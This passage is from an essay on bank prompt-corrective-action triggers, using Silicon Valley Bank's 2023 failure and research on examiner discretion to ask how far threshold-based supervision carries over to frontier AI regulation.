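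This is good evidence that earlier closure saves the fund money, but weaker evidence for the capital rule itself, since the strictly and leniently supervised banks faced the same rule. If similar banks under the same thresholds could close a year apart depending on who examined them, examiners must still have had a lot of discretion in valuing loans. Correia and colleagues similarly say in the revised summary of their research that supervisors usually close a bank on the basis of "hard information about book equity", but that they helped to produce that information by making the bank recognise its losses.

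### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its reported capital was well above every minimum. Its deposits came mainly from technology start-ups, and it had invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

The accounting rules kept most of those losses out of the bank's capital. A bank that intends to keep a bond until it matures can record it at cost, minus certain adjustments, whatever the market price. This makes some sense because a government-backed bond is normally repaid in full if the holder can wait. According to ICAEW, an accountancy body, the market value of the bank's held-to-maturity bonds was $15 billion below their recorded value, while its reported equity was $16 billion. The bank had also chosen to leave losses on its available-for-sale bonds out of its regulatory capital.

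At the end of 2022, the parent company's main capital ratio was 12.1 per cent. The Federal Reserve calculates that counting the losses on available-for-sale bonds would have lowered it to 10.4 per cent, still well above the minimum. Counting the held-to-maturity losses as well, with the same tax adjustment, would have left about $0.7 billion of capital and a ratio of roughly 0.6 per cent.

On 8 March the company announced that it had sold bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and planned to raise new capital. The next day customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). More than 94 per cent of deposits had been uninsured at the end of 2022, which gave customers good reason to withdraw quickly. On 10 March customers asked for another $100 billion, and California's regulator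 closed the bank. The FDIC later put the loss to the fund at about $16.1 billion. Even if the ratio had been accurate, a process with steps of 45 and 90 days would have been too slow at that point.

A different measure, the *liquidity coverage ratio*, would have given a warning. It compares the cash and easily sold assets a bank holds with what it might have to pay out in a bad month. The Federal Reserve estimates that Silicon Valley Bank would have been below the full requirement of 100 per cent at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023. But the requirement did not apply to it, because Congress and the Federal Reserve had relaxed the rules in 2018 and 2019 for banks of its size. A reduced version was due to apply in late 2023, and the bank would have passed it. If the full requirement had applied, the bank might have managed its cash differently.

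Supervisors could have acted without a numerical trigger. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that they identified concerns as early as 2018 but did not escalate them in time, and that the Federal Reserve's procedures often gave examiners no measurable criteria for escalating. In *Failure of SVB Oversight* (2026), Rosengren and Comati find the same dependence on uninsured deposits and long-term bonds from about the time the bank passed $10 billion in assets in 2008. They argue that American supervision responds to losses after they occur instead of to risks when banks take them on. The bank's risks were very profitable for more than a decade, which would have made it hard for supervisors to tell its managers to stop.

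### Why the trigger has barely changed

GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider adding triggers based on measures other than capital, such as loan quality. The regulators considered the idea but did not adopt it. In 2024 GAO asked Congress to consider requiring such triggers, and by February 2026 Congress had not acted. The statute already lets regulators add new capital measures and change most of the thresholds, yet in 2011 the thresholds were still those set in 1992. Regulators revised the capital rules in 2013, but the process still depended on capital when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

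An earlier trigger would produce more false alarms. Correia and colleagues estimate that supervisors could use their confidential ratings to identify about 75 per cent of failures a year ahead while wrongly flagging fewer than 1 per cent of the other banks. To identify nearly 90 per cent, they would have to flag about 5 per cent of the others. If 100 out of 8,000 banks were going to fail next year, supervisors would catch 75 of them with at most 79 false alarms in the first case, and about 90 with about 395 false alarms in the second. If each flag led to mandatory restrictions, the regulator would restrict more than 300 additional healthy banks to catch about 15 more failing ones.

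The ratings may also look more accurate than they are. Supervisors decide when most failing banks close, so a bad rating partly predicts the supervisors' own next decision. And if a bad rating led automatically to severe measures, examiners might become reluctant to give one.

### Gaming the figures

Banks can respond to a size threshold by staying below it. Economists call this *bunching*, because it leaves a cluster of banks just under the line. Suppose a rule applies from $10 billion in assets and costs a bank $20 million a year, and the bank earns 1 per cent a year on its assets. Growing from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion adds $2 million in annual earnings and $20 million in annual costs. The bank has to reach about $12 billion before the added earnings cover the cost, so it may stop growing or wait until it can make one large acquisition.

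Under the rules before 2019, a bank with more than $10 billion of foreign exposure had to meet the full liquidity requirement. The Federal Reserve says Silicon Valley Bank might have managed its exposure and size to avoid this. That is a judgement about one bank and does not measure how common the practice is. In fact the bank grew from about $50 billion in assets to more than $200 billion in four years, passing several thresholds.

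The steps a bank takes to stay above the capital threshold are often harmless. A bank that raises $20 million from shareholders to avoid restrictions has $20 million more to absorb losses. This serves the law's purpose, whereas trimming a training run to stay below a compute threshold does not.

The harmful way to meet a capital threshold is to delay admitting losses. Correia and colleagues measured how banks revised their reported equity after examiners visited. Among banks within a year of failure, 30 per cent revised it downward and only 2 per cent upward. Revisions after examinations can account for up to half of the fall in a bank's capital over its last five years. Some of these banks may have made honest estimates that became outdated as the market fell. But banks made more revisions after visits from the stricter federal examiners than after visits from state examiners, so at least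 some of the losses would have stayed hidden for longer under a more lenient examiner.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The closest match to a capital ratio in AI law is the list of reportable incidents. California requires a report of stolen model weights only after somebody is killed or injured, so the trigger lags behind the danger, much as a capital ratio does. Training compute, by contrast, is known early but is a poor guide to the danger.

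The pressure to delay is also similar in banking and frontier AI. A bank that values its own loans and a developer that classifies its own incidents both have reasons to choose the answer that avoids intervention, and officials may prefer not to challenge them. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. Most frontier developers are large, and many other businesses depend on them. But officials can also act too hastily, as they may have done with Anthropic in June 2026, and a duty to act would not correct that.

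Bank supervisors start with much better information than AI regulators because AI developers have no comparable set of accounts. The U.S. banking statute calls for accounting principles that "accurately reflect the capital" of banks and help regulators act promptly. Banks report their finances every quarter, and examiners usually visit every 12 or 18 months, or more often when a bank is in trouble. Even so, many failing banks reported more equity than they had.

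Regulators can also test a capital threshold against past bank failures. About 550 of the roughly 10,000 banks in the data used by Correia and colleagues failed between 2000 and 2023, which is enough to estimate how many failures a given trigger would catch and how many healthy banks it would flag. No frontier model has caused the kind of catastrophe the AI laws describe, so estimates of the error rates of a hacking test like the one in the sketched presumption clause would rest on expert guesses about which models were dangerous.

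Mistakes are also easier to repair in banking than in AI regulation. When supervisors close a failing bank, another bank usually takes over all its deposits. Closing a bank too early can wipe out its shareholders and reduce lending, and closing it too late costs the insurance fund more money. When the government suspends an AI model, customers have to find a replacement themselves and rebuild whatever depended on it. If the government acts too late, the harm may include deaths.
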